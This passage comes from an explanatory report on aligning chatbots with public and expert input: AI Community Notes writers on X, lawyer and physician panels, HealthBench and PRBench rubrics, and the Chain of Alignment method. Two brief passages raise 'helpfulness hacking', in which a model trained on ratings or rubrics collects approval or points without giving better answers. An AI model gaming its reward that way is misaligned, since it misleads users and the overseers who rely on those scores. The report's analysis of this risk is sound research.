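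A writer's hit rate also determines which posts they receive. The smallest feed contains about 430 posts a day, and several users have asked for a check on each one. The largest contains about 24,000, many included because someone asked the chatbot Grok in a reply whether the post was true. Posts reach the largest feed sooner, at a median age of about three hours instead of ten, but a smaller share of them need a note. Only writers with a good record get access to the largest feed.

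The Community Writer, run by Grok's developer SpaceXAI, uses the interface the most and has the same limits as outside writers. A model first predicts which posts could get a note that is shown. Two versions of Grok then research each selected post and draft notes. Grok 4.20 works from detailed instructions, while CN Grok has had extra training on Community Notes data, including what people found helpful in the past. This training has a similar aim to RLCF, although Miller and colleagues do not say what reward they used.

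Drafts then go through filters, which SpaceXAI calls rejectors. One is another version of Grok, trained to predict whether contributors will approve a note. A second compares the draft with the writer's recent successes and failures, and a third checks screenshots of the post against the cited sources. For example, a note claiming that a picture is old must link to a page with exactly that picture. The filters reject most drafts. During four weeks in June 2026, the largest feed supplied about 683,000 posts. The Community Writer drafted notes for about 77,000 of them, submitted notes on about 9,000, and had notes shown on 946.

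After submission, a deletion model processes the incoming ratings every 60 seconds, sorted by the raters' viewpoint. It can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts failure with high confidence, or after five under its ordinary threshold. This saves volunteers from rating notes that are likely to fail, and deleted notes still count against the quota. It also means that a note can be removed before the full vote, based on a few early ratings and a forecast of how everyone else would rate it.

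Between 2 and 29 June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes that X showed, while its notes received 22 per cent of contributors' ratings. Its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to be shown as everyone else's. When it and another writer both wrote notes on a post, it was first 60 per cent of the time, not counting notes it had deleted. The daily number of notes shown, from AI and human writers combined, rose by 86 per cent in the year after the first AI writer joined.

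AI notes partly added to human work and partly replaced it by coming first. Of the posts with a shown note, 42 per cent had only AI proposals and 30 per cent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues take the first figure as a sign that people saw the AI note and felt no need to write another. That is plausible, but volunteers may never have noticed some of these posts anyway, or may have stopped trying to compete.

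All six authors work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, so they are reporting on a system they run, but outsiders can check the counts using the public data. A harder problem is that the results cover the whole chain of post selection, drafting, filtering and deletion, so they do not isolate the effect of training a model on community ratings. They also measure approval, which the system optimises, so a model that had learned "helpfulness hacking" would do well on the same figures.

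### A field test of AI notes

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) provides more detailed evidence on how people judge AI notes. Li and Bakker had both worked on the RLCF proposal, but they built their AI note writer from commercially available models and did not train it on note ratings. Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was needed and, if so, wrote it. The instructions called for sources from across the political spectrum. The writer produced no note for 29 per cent of posts because it judged them unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 7 per cent because it lacked evidence.

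From November 2025 to January 2026, it published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes "helpful" more often and "not helpful" less often than the human notes.

The size of the advantage depended heavily on who was rating. On the scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), the researchers' main statistical model puts the AI advantage at

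0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²,

where f is the rater's viewpoint factor, negative on the left and positive on the right. For a centrist the advantage is about 0.10, and for a rater at −0.5 it is nearly the same. At +0.5 it shrinks to about 0.01, and beyond roughly +0.55 it turns negative, so the equation predicts that strongly right-leaning raters prefer human notes. The exact crossing point depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A separate version of the analysis, which simply sorts raters into three groups, gives the same picture, with an advantage of about 0.01 on the right.

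This result is awkward for a bridging system because the AI notes, though rated better on average across the spectrum, gained most where approval was easiest to increase and least among one of the groups whose agreement matters most. The difference was also modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on one post. The two ratings were equal in 71 per cent of these comparisons, and the AI note was rated higher in 54.4 per cent of the rest.

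X showed only 13.07 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.02 per cent of the human ones, even though the AI notes had better ratings. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. X passed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66 per cent of the human notes came first. Earlier notes collect more ratings, and the scoring formula keeps scores lower for notes with fewer ratings. The median was 51 ratings for human notes and 22 for AI notes.

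To remove the effect of timing, the researchers recalculated the scores using only contributors who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18, a statistically significant difference. X would have shown 2.40 per cent of the AI notes and 1.89 per cent of the human notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Both shares are low because the restriction left each note with few ratings. The recalculation supports the claim that timing hurt the AI notes, but it is only weak evidence that X would otherwise have shown more of them.

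Contributors can tick reasons for their ratings, which help to explain the result. In favourable ratings, they credited good sources 58.2 per cent of the time for AI notes and 51.2 per cent for human notes. In unfavourable ratings, they called AI notes argumentative or biased 15.4 per cent of the time, compared with 22.3 per cent for human notes. But they marked the two kinds of note as incorrect at about the same rate, 24.0 per cent for AI and 22.6 per cent for human notes. The AI notes' advantage seems to have come more from tone and sourcing than from fewer perceived errors. The AI notes cited outlets that independent reviewers rate as more reliable, so the better impression of their sources had some basis.

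The AI writer's most common mistake was correcting posts that didn't need it. Raters who criticised AI notes said they were unnecessary in 36.6 per cent of cases, against 25.7 per cent for human notes, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. The AI did best on health, medicine and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had little or no advantage over human writers on posts about AI-generated content.

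The test does not show whether training models on community ratings (RLCF) is worthwhile. Careful instructions alone were enough for commercial models to match or beat the average volunteer with most raters, so RLCF would have to improve on that result. Right-leaning raters responded less favorably, so there was room for improvement with them.

### Human suggestions on AI drafts

Volunteers can help revise AI-written notes as well as rate them. In Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note at an experienced contributor's request, and other contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. The system may then replace the draft with a new version, and does so more readily when the draft is unhelpful. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) examined all 19,146 versions of notes that the feature produced up to 5 May 2026,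 which covered 10,600 posts and received 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

Contributors rated the final versions as significantly more helpful than the first drafts, and notes with seven or more versions improved more than notes with two or three. Scores often fell before they rose again. Notes improved more when suggestions disputed a claim or came from very active raters, and less when suggestions came from people at the political extremes.

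De and colleagues conclude that human feedback makes the notes better. Their evidence fits that conclusion but does not prove it. They did not test drafts that Grok revised without suggestions, and a second attempt might have helped anyway. Weak drafts are also the most likely to be replaced, and a score that is low partly by chance tends to rise the next time. Either effect would produce the finding that drafts with lower scores improved more. The two versions were also judged partly by different people, since only 40.9 per cent of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second.

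Even with the improvement, X showed just 1.8 per cent of collaborative notes, compared with 14.1 per cent of notes written by AI alone and 9.0 per cent of those written by people alone. A shortage of raters is a large part of the reason. A note effectively needs about ten ratings to appear, but the median collaborative note had only five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human notes. Each new version is also treated as a new note and has to collect ratings from scratch. De and colleagues suggest carrying some earlier ratings forward.

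The comparison is a little unfair to the collaborative notes, because 76.5 per cent of the posts they covered had no other kind of note. Some of these posts may have been harder to check or less interesting to volunteers. Although most collaborative notes fail, the few that succeed can therefore add coverage.

Two other findings matter for using the method beyond fact-checking. First, the participants were a narrow group. Most of them (83.3 per cent) had already earned the right to write notes, and participants were more polarised than other raters. Second, new versions incorporated 37.7 per cent of the criticisms of sources but only 1.2 per cent of the suggestions that expressed moral or personal values. That filtering is sensible for a note about an old video, but in a process for deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion, it would discard much of what the public wanted to say.

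### From note-writing to chatbots

CN Grok and related models write or screen Community Notes rather than answer the public's questions about medicine, law or politics. No developer is known to have trained a general chatbot on bridging ratings of its answers.

The nearest example is an experiment by Anthropic, in which members of the public contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. They used Polis, an online tool that groups participants by their voting patterns. Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that it showed less social bias than a model trained on the standard constitution. Participants voted on rules, as in Aligned, rather than rating the model's answers. OpenAI's survey of about 1,000 people did collect ratings of answers, but the company used them to propose changes to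 its Model Spec.

Communities can also guide a chatbot without retraining the company's underlying model. In CIP's *Community Models*, groups such as Sri Lankan journalists wrote their own constitutions. For each question, the AI drafts an answer, checks it against the community's constitution and revises it before replying. Each community can have its own rules, so nobody has to find a single answer that everyone can accept.

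A developer could rely less on filtering with a chatbot than with notes. The Community Writer owes much of its success to withholding drafts. On the largest feed, it submitted notes for fewer than one in eight of the posts for which it had written a draft. A chatbot that refused seven out of eight questions would be useless, so the trained model itself would need to be much better.

The other problem is collecting the ratings. The Community Notes formula estimates people's viewpoints from how they rate the same items. Thousands of contributors can see the same post, but most chatbot conversations are private and happen once. A developer would have to pay or persuade a varied group of people to rate a shared set of answers, then hope that the results also applied to questions nobody had rated.

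SpaceXAI is better placed than its rivals to try this, since it already has the ratings and has used Community Notes data to train one version of Grok to write notes and another to screen them. Other companies can study the public data and submit notes through the interface. But, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, X prohibits using its interfaces or content to train or fine-tune "a foundation or frontier model", the kind of large general-purpose model that chatbots run on.

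## The case for expert panels

Supporters of expert panels have in mind answers where bad advice looks much like good advice to anyone without training. A Community Notes volunteer can follow a link and see whether a video is old, but few volunteers could tell whether an answer about dizziness leaves out the symptom that should send someone to hospital.

Supporters of expert panels argue that specialists have seen what happens to people who act on poor advice, and so can foresee harms that lay raters miss. Specialists also have professional duties toward the people they advise, and they can give reasons for their judgments that others can check.

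*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) makes this case for law, and its best example concerns confidentiality. What a client tells an attorney is usually protected from disclosure in court, but what a user tells a chatbot is not. Someone who describes an offence while asking a chatbot for help may therefore create evidence for the prosecution. A lay rater could give top marks to an accurate, clear and polite answer that doesn't mention this risk.

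Professional duty is a weaker argument for expert panels than it first appears. One lawyer told Cheong and colleagues that even an informal suggestion can expose an attorney to discipline or a negligence claim. But lawyers owe those duties mainly to clients, and a chatbot user is not the client of a lawyer who once helped write a rule. Experts may bring their professional habits to a panel, but they mostly don't face the same liability there.

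Experts can do three different jobs for an AI company. They can name the considerations that should affect an answer, write rubrics for grading answers, or advise the company as a standing council.

### Naming the considerations

A University of Washington team, one of the ten that OpenAI funded in 2023, asked lawyers to name the considerations that matter when a chatbot answers a legal question. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, which borrows from case law, where judges' decisions in individual disputes guide later ones. The team started from cases because broad instructions are hard to apply. On its project page, the team asks, for instance, what it means for a chatbot to be "harmless" when someone uses it for online therapy.

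The team began with 33 "seed" cases, which were realistic legal questions. Many came from the Reddit forum r/legaladvice, and others from cases that a practising attorney on the team knew. In August 2023, 20 legal experts discussed them in six online workshops. (Cheong and colleagues, reporting on the same project, count seven.)

The experts compared five reply templates. The chatbot could warn that the question might violate its content policy, refuse and recommend a professional, answer in general terms, answer specifically with relevant facts, or ask a follow-up question. A template counted as appropriate if the expert had no concerns about a member of the public reading that kind of answer. The experts then explained which facts about the case had influenced their choice, and the team called these facts "key dimensions".

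In one case, the owner of a mobile-game company asks what its legal strategy should include. The company has millions of users across the United States. Its games are free, but it earns money from small purchases within them, from advertisements and from selling user data. The lawyers wanted to know:

- whether the company operates in states with privacy laws
- whether its advertising providers also collect data
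- whether any users are minors
- what kind of data it collects
- how its terms of service are worded

Next, the team gave GPT-4 the original case, one of these dimensions and the number of variants to write. This let the team turn one point from a workshop, about advertising providers, into three test questions with little effort. In the first, the providers collect no data. In the second, they collect data but keep it to themselves, and in the third they share it with the game company.

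Each crowd worker then saw a case with five answers, one per template, and rated every answer from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it was, how likely it was to harm them, and how likely it was to harm others who asked the same question. Workers could also edit variants that were confusing or made no sense.

The team wanted to build a store of cases and judgments that a chatbot could consult, so that it would give a new question the kind of answer people had approved for similar ones. When the team described the project, it had yet to make a chatbot look up and apply these precedents, and it had not published the results of the crowd pilot.

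*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares this method with training a model on a written constitution. It likens the constitution to the theory that judges decide by interpreting principles, and this method to the rival theory that they decide by analogy with earlier cases. Caputo, who has since begun working with the Washington researchers, notes that precedents sometimes support more than one result. A judge must then turn to values such as justice, and someone has to decide whose values count. Having more cases would make this problem less frequent but would not remove it.

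### What the lawyers concluded

Cheong and colleagues drew 25 dimensions from the workshops, covering the user, the question, the AI system's abilities and the effects of its answer. In this version of the study, the lawyers chose from seven possible responses. Most thought a chatbot could give legal information but should not give a legal opinion. None favoured a bare content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions.

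A chatbot gives information when it states that driving under the influence is illegal in Washington state, but it gives an opinion when it tells a user that falling asleep in the driver's seat of a parked car after drinking could count as that offence, because it applies the law to the user's situation. The lawyers also treated predictions about winning a case and advice that weighs risks against rewards as opinion. Texas has a similar rule for its court staff, who may explain how to file a small claim but may not advise someone on whether to file one.

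The line between legal information and legal advice is not always clear. Cheong and colleagues cite a Connecticut case in which a court found that publishing a booklet on trusts and tax amounted to giving an unauthorised legal opinion.

The most discussed proposal was that the chatbot ask follow-up questions, as a lawyer does at a first meeting. Users often leave out facts that matter, and a conversation could help them work out what to ask. But one lawyer thought that narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them would "make the AI become your lawyer". Others worried that the questions would draw out more personal details in a conversation that had no legal protection.

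The lawyers differed most on how far a chatbot should go in answering legal questions. Some resisted any role for AI, while others saw a way to reach people who would otherwise get no help. They also disagreed about whether better technology would stop chatbots from inventing court cases, and whether a model with enough data could give standard advice or would always miss the particulars of a case. Those who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal answers. With only 20 participants, we cannot tell whether experience had reassured them or whether enthusiasts had used it more.

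These opinions date from the time of GPT-4, and the worries about accuracy are probably the most outdated. The worries about confidentiality and liability depend on the law, so a more capable model does not resolve them.

The workshops show that specialists can turn a vague worry about legal advice into a detailed list that a developer could use. They offer less support for the claim that lay people would have missed these points, because the team did not ask clients or other lay users about the same cases.

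### Writing rubrics

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria, roughly ten per conversation. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and whether the model followed instructions.

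Criteria that describe errors or dangers carry negative points. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the scoring rule:

case score = total points for criteria met / maximum possible positive points

A model's overall score is the average of its case scores, limited to between 0 and 1. The rubric below, invented for illustration, applies the rule to two answers to the dizzy user.

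| Criterion | Points | Blunt answer | Careful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends urgent care for fainting or chest pain | +9 | no | yes |
| Explains that a drop in blood pressure is a common cause | +5 | yes | yes |
| Suggests standing up slowly | +3 | yes | yes |
| Asks about medicines | +3 | no | no |
| States a definite diagnosis | −6 | yes | no |
| **Case score** | | **2/20 = 0.10** | **17/20 = 0.85** |

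Both answers contain the same correct explanation, but the rubric scores them differently and records why. A company can see that the blunt answer did not mention urgent care, which it could not learn from a rating of "somewhat helpful".

OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. To check its grading, OpenAI compared it with physicians' grades of the same answers. The comparison data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for a perfect match.

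The check used only 34 "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. It therefore gives only indirect evidence about how well GPT-4.1 handles the tens of thousands of criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations.

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, extended the method to law and finance in *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), recruiting 182 professionals. The lawyers needed a law degree, and the finance specialists needed a master's degree, a chartered financial analyst qualification or at least six years' experience. The recruits wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own work or questions from clients, and gave each task 10 to 30 criteria.

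The writers placed each criterion in one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then gave it a whole number of points between −10 and 10. Each criterion had to test one thing and be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether an answer met it. A second specialist reviewed each task. When independent experts checked the finished rubrics, they agreed with 93.9 per cent of the criteria. Scale AI chose o4-mini as its grader, and the model matched experts (macro F1 of 0.801) almost as well as two experts matched each other (0.813).

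A company can use a rubric to train a model as well as to test it. Akyürek and colleagues note that researchers are exploring rubrics as rewards, so that training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The panel's points would then influence the model directly. But the model could also learn to collect points without giving better advice, a risk similar to "helpfulness hacking" in crowd ratings. Hisada and colleagues cite earlier work showing that rubric grading can miss errors nobody anticipated, and training on a rubric could make those errors more common.

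### How models score

OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 on HealthBench in 2025, compared with 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, a harder test of questions that clinicians ask. At least three physicians reviewed every example, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses.

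On this test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 out of 100 inside OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 outside it. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it.

Newer models have scored higher. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 60.5 in July 2026, according to the score tracker LLM Reference, which reports scores adjusted for answer length. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, though LLM Reference warns that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scoring methods are not comparable. In September, the medical AI company OpenEvidence reported that its specialised model Darwin had outscored both, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

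Models had more room for improvement in law and finance. In November 2025, the best of 20 models scored 0.51 on PRBench's finance tasks and 0.50 on its legal tasks. On the hardest tasks, the best scores were 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law. Models often reached a sound conclusion through incomplete reasoning, which a client would struggle to notice.

Physicians can still grade medical answers even if models now write better ones, because recognising a good answer is a different skill from writing one, and a rubric panel needs the former. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), one group of physicians wrote answers and a separate panel of physicians rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher, so the finding itself relies on physicians' judgment. Such tests also do not measure physicians' usual work, since they rarely write chat replies to strangers, as OpenAI acknowledges.

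Physicians' role in writing rubrics is also changing. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, GPT-5.5 drafted the criteria and specialists reviewed them. The specialists accepted 80.7 per cent of its proposals and rewrote only 4.4 per cent of the criteria from scratch. They were needed most to change a rubric's structure and points. A reviewer may approve a plausible draft too readily, so two other physicians checked each item without knowing who or what had written it. Both approved 93.6 per cent of the criteria.

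### Advising as a standing council

A standing council or network stays in place between projects. OpenAI has a network of more than 260 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties, who together cover 49 languages. Many of them also worked on HealthBench, a company spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*.

OpenAI asks these physicians whether sample answers are accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. The physicians also describe what an ideal answer would do and point out failures, such as sounding too confident or not sending someone to a doctor. OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics. By June 2026 they had reviewed more than 700,000 answers.

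Physicians can also test a product before release. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work and rated 99.6 per cent of the responses safe and accurate. If each conversation received one rating, about 28 responses were not rated safe and accurate.

This is mostly individual review. A small council can give collective advice on broader questions, such as what healthy chatbot use looks like. That is closer to the role of OpenAI's well-being council, which later had a dispute with the company.

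### Who picks the experts?

Whoever chooses the panel can influence its conclusions. The Washington team recruited its lawyers through mailing lists and personal networks. Of the 20 lawyers, 18 worked in the United States and 14 used AI regularly. Since regular users were more open to personal answers, a panel of lawyers who avoided AI might have recommended stricter limits. OpenAI recruits the physicians whose criteria it uses to grade its models.

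The Japanese study shows how much a panel's background can matter. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models twice, once with a plain translation of the HealthBench rubrics and once with the version that Japanese physicians had approved. On the criteria that differed, 17.7 per cent of the verdicts flipped. Repeating the grading flipped 7.3 per cent, so chance explains only part of the difference. In one case about cough syrup, a rubric with only the drug's name changed would have penalised a correct statement about the Japanese product. The ranking of the models stayed much the same, so a company looking only at overall scores could have missed the problem. The problem arose even though HealthBench had recruited physicians from 60 countries.

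The choice of questions also matters. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an article in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 HealthBench conversations about mental health. Postpartum depression accounted for 26.8 per cent of them, suicidal crisis for 4.5 per cent and psychosis for 0.9 per cent, which is about three conversations. Even an excellent panel of psychiatrists could learn little from three conversations about how a model handles psychosis.

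Some evidence supports expert panels. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the physician explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in HealthBench verdicts, so replacing one member of the pool with another would make little systematic difference. But OpenAI had assembled the whole pool, and the physicians were applying existing criteria, so we can infer little from this figure about what a different group would have put in the rubric.

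Openness is a better answer to the objection. OpenAI published the HealthBench conversations and criteria, so researchers in Japan could find and correct the foreign assumptions in them. It also named physicians who took part, and Becker's Hospital Review traced 13 of them to American hospitals and health systems. A company could go further by letting professional bodies nominate panel members, or by drawing names at random from a register of licensed practitioners. Either method would stop the company from choosing the members itself, although a professional body has interests of its own.

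### Does expertise confer authority over values?

Even a well-chosen panel has to make value judgments when it sets a rubric's points. The dizziness rubric deducts six points for a definite diagnosis. If the penalty were two points, the blunt answer would score 0.30 instead of 0.10. The right penalty depends partly on how much risk users should be free to take, which is not a medical question.

Real rubrics contain many judgments of this kind. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort HealthBench's consensus criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, where normative criteria call for a value judgment. The models classed 70.3 per cent as normative by majority vote. The exact share is uncertain, because the models agreed only moderately and their individual figures ranged from 70.6 to 91.2 per cent. Even so, writing these rubrics is hard to describe as a purely technical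 task.

Lawyers also have a financial reason to keep legal opinions for themselves. The distinction between information and opinion comes partly from rules that bar people without a licence from practising law, and Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that critics blame these rules for limiting access to affordable help. A tenant facing eviction might reasonably prefer an imperfect opinion to none. The public has grounds to ask whether the workshop participants acted on this financial motive, though nothing in the workshops suggests that they did.

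Supporters can reply that professional values are more than panelists' personal tastes. Cheong and colleagues describe legal ethics as the product of centuries of experience, and people already rely on those standards when they consult a lawyer. But chatbot users have not chosen the panel and usually do not know it exists, whereas clients choose their lawyer and can ignore the advice or ask someone else. The philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that knowing better does not by itself give anyone authority over others.

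The Washington team responded by limiting what the experts decide. Its lawyers identified the considerations, and members of the public judged which answers were appropriate. On its project page, the team justifies this division by saying it expects perceived legitimacy to be greater when people know that the process took their opinions into account.

This lets the public decide how much risk is acceptable, but the experts still influence which questions the public sees. GPT-4 wrote its variants along dimensions that came from the lawyers, and crowd workers could only partly fill gaps by editing the variants. Some of the lawyers pointed out that advice is of little use if the person cannot afford to follow it. If none of them had thought of this, the crowd might never have seen a case that tested it.

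## The case for dividing the work between public and experts

In the University of Washington project, lawyers named the considerations and members of the public judged the answers. Three of its researchers later joined a project that divided the work differently: the public would say what a chatbot's answers should achieve, and experts would find the rules most likely to achieve it. Most people can say they want a dizzy user to get help in time without being frightened needlessly, but far fewer know which sentence in an answer would bring that about.

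### What a rating mixes together

*Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with the example of Alice, a member of the public rating a chatbot's answers to a user in a health crisis. Alice wants the user to survive, so she prefers whichever answer she expects to improve the user's chances. But she has no medical training, may lack context, and may not foresee that some advice backfires. Her rating therefore depends on both what she wants and what she predicts each answer will do. If her prediction is wrong, a model trained on the rating learns to do something she doesn't want.

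The researchers call this "normative-empirical conflation". The wish is the normative part and the forecast is the empirical part. In simplified notation, a person's rating of answer a is roughly

rating(a) = Σ_j w_j × Δp(j | a),

where w_j is how much the person wants outcome j, and Δp(j | a) is how much they expect the answer to change the chance of that outcome.

Suppose survival is the only outcome at stake, and Alice and another rater, Ben, both give it a weight of 1. The answer tells the user to call an ambulance at once. Alice expects this to raise the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, so her rating is +0.10. Ben expects it to lower the chance by 5 points because a frightened person would close the chat, so his rating is −0.05. A bridging formula would record a disagreement, although both want the same thing. If a company replaced both forecasts with a physician's estimate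 of an 8-point increase, both ratings would become +0.08.

A written constitution only partly solves this. A principle such as "choose the response that has the most good qualities" leaves the value judgment to the model that applies it. Precise rules avoid that, but if the public votes on them, voters again have to guess what each rule would do.

Konya and colleagues separate objectives from rules. Objectives state the outcomes people want a chatbot to cause or avoid, and the values it should respect in doing so. Rules describe behaviour that a grader can observe in an answer. The "chain" runs from the public to the objectives, then to the rules, and finally to the model's answers.

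### From aims to rules

The team tried this on three kinds of mental health question: general information and everyday troubles, non-urgent problems, and high-risk cases such as an imminent danger of self-harm. For each kind, about 600 participants in the United States and seven mental health experts produced the objectives in four steps:

1. **Generate.** About 300 participants discussed the subject in writing on Remesh, an online dialogue platform, and submitted statements about outcomes and values. About ten people voted on each statement, and software predicted everyone else's votes. GPT-4 turned the statements with max-min agreement above roughly 50 per cent into draft objectives.
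2. **Refine.** The experts edited the drafts in a workshop lasting up to two hours.
3. **Vote.** About 300 participants voted on each edited objective and on the whole set, and ranked the objectives.
4. **Ratify.** The team kept objectives with more than 75 per cent support overall and more than 66 per cent in every demographic group.

Each final set contained five to seven good outcomes, five to seven bad outcomes and five to seven values. Between 96 and 98 per cent of voters supported each set as a whole. When voters were grouped by factors such as party, religion, income and excitement about AI, support in the least favourable group was still between 92 and 96 per cent.

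The experts then turned to rules. GPT-4 drafted some from the experts' explanations of why particular answers were good or bad, and the experts proposed others after rating answers themselves. Merging and trimming left 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question. Some examples show how much more specific the rules are than the objectives:

| Kind of question | Objective | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| General information | The user understands the issue better | Try to cite vetted studies or websites |
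| Non-urgent | The user does not form a clinically inaccurate picture | Never say that a recommendation "will" improve a symptom |
| High-risk | The user avoids impulsive actions | Avoid unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as ending a relationship |

Several experts judged whether each rule would help, hurt or make no difference to each objective. The alignment between rule r and objective j is

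φ_rj = i_rj − d_rj,

where i_rj is the share of experts who expected the rule to increase the chance of achieving the objective, and d_rj is the share who expected it to decrease that chance. If four out of five experts expect a rule to help and one expects it to hurt, the alignment is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Averaging over all the objectives for that kind of question gives the rule's weight, φ_r. The weights ran from 0.13 to 0.65, with an average of 0.35, so the experts expected every rule to do more good than harm.

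These numbers show how many experts expect a benefit but not how large a benefit they expect. If every expert expects one rule to save lives and another to help a little, both rules get the same alignment with an objective.

### Scoring an answer

To score an answer, GPT-4o first grades how well it follows each rule, from −1 (breaks it) to +1 (follows it). The weighted average of these grades, s_r, is the rule-based reward:

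RBR = Σ_r (s_r × φ_r) / Σ_r φ_r

Take two rules with weights of 0.6 and 0.2. An answer that follows the first and breaks the second scores

(0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.

With equal weights, the same answer would score 0. In practice, though, the weights made little difference. Removing them lowered the correlation with the experts' own judgments from 0.842 to 0.833, a change too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size.

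Several experts judged directly how well each of the 65 answers in that sample served the objectives, and the team compared their average verdict with the rule-based reward. The correlation was 0.841, where 1 is a perfect match. With so few answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.90. The reward also had an AUC of 0.964, which means that, given one answer the experts judged positively and one they judged negatively, it would score the positive one higher about 96 per cent of the time.

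This is good evidence that a model applying written rules can approximate experts' judgments of an answer. It is weaker evidence that the score tracks what the public wants, because no members of the public judged the 65 answers. If clinicians understand "validated and reassured" differently from the people who voted for it, the score reflects the clinicians' understanding. Konya and colleagues also do not say whether the graders helped write the rules. If they did, some of the agreement shows only that the graders were consistent with themselves.

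A smaller finding supports asking experts what a rule will do instead of whether they like it. The experts' personal support for a rule correlated weakly and negatively with how useful the rule was for scoring answers (−0.17 on average). The rule's alignment with the objectives correlated weakly and positively with usefulness (0.23), but this correlation was almost zero in high-risk cases.

### Why support was so high

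Konya and colleagues contrast their 96 to 98 per cent support with the 76 per cent for a mental health policy developed through an earlier process, Collective Dialogues. They suspect support was higher because they separated aims from forecasts, since people who disagree about what works can still agree on what they want.

Collective Dialogues was one of the ten projects OpenAI funded in 2023. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes three trials, on medical advice, wars and vaccines. In each trial, 250 or 300 Americans learned about the issue and discussed it on Remesh. GPT-4 turned their points of agreement into 30 to 40 possible policy clauses, and the organisers picked 7 to 15. Experts revised the policy, a second group of the same size commented on it, and about 1,000 people voted on the result. Each trial took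 about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in participant payments.

| Policy | Overall support | Support in the least favourable group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% |

Even the vaccine policy had the support of 72 per cent of Republicans. Across all the dialogues, 75 per cent of participants tended to trust the process.

None of these three policies was about mental health. The 76 per cent in the 2023 results was support for one clause of the medical advice policy, the one telling the chatbot to respond kindly in a crisis and give helpline details. The policy as a whole had 75 per cent support. None of the three is therefore a close match for the later experiment, which also used different participants and a different subject. A proper test would randomly assign people to vote on aims or on rules for the same problem.

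The votes on individual clauses suggest what such a test might find. Some specific rules were almost as popular as the later objectives. For example, 94 per cent of voters supported a rule against revealing information that could endanger someone involved in a war. Other clauses were less popular. After doctors pointed out that the draft referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, the team added a ranking that put medical society guidelines first and doctors' opinions last, which only 64 per cent supported.

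Supporters of dividing the work could fairly say that most voters lack the expertise to rank meta-analyses against society guidelines. Under the later method, voters would choose an aim, such as accurate information, and experts would choose the ranking. Support would rise even though no one had changed their mind about the ranking.

Broad aims may also be popular because they leave so much undecided. Few people would vote against helping a user avoid impulsive actions. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) raises this worry about democratic approaches generally. People may be able to agree only on the "lowest common normative denominator", which has too little content to guide a model. Someone then has to add to it, and the public hasn't approved the additions.

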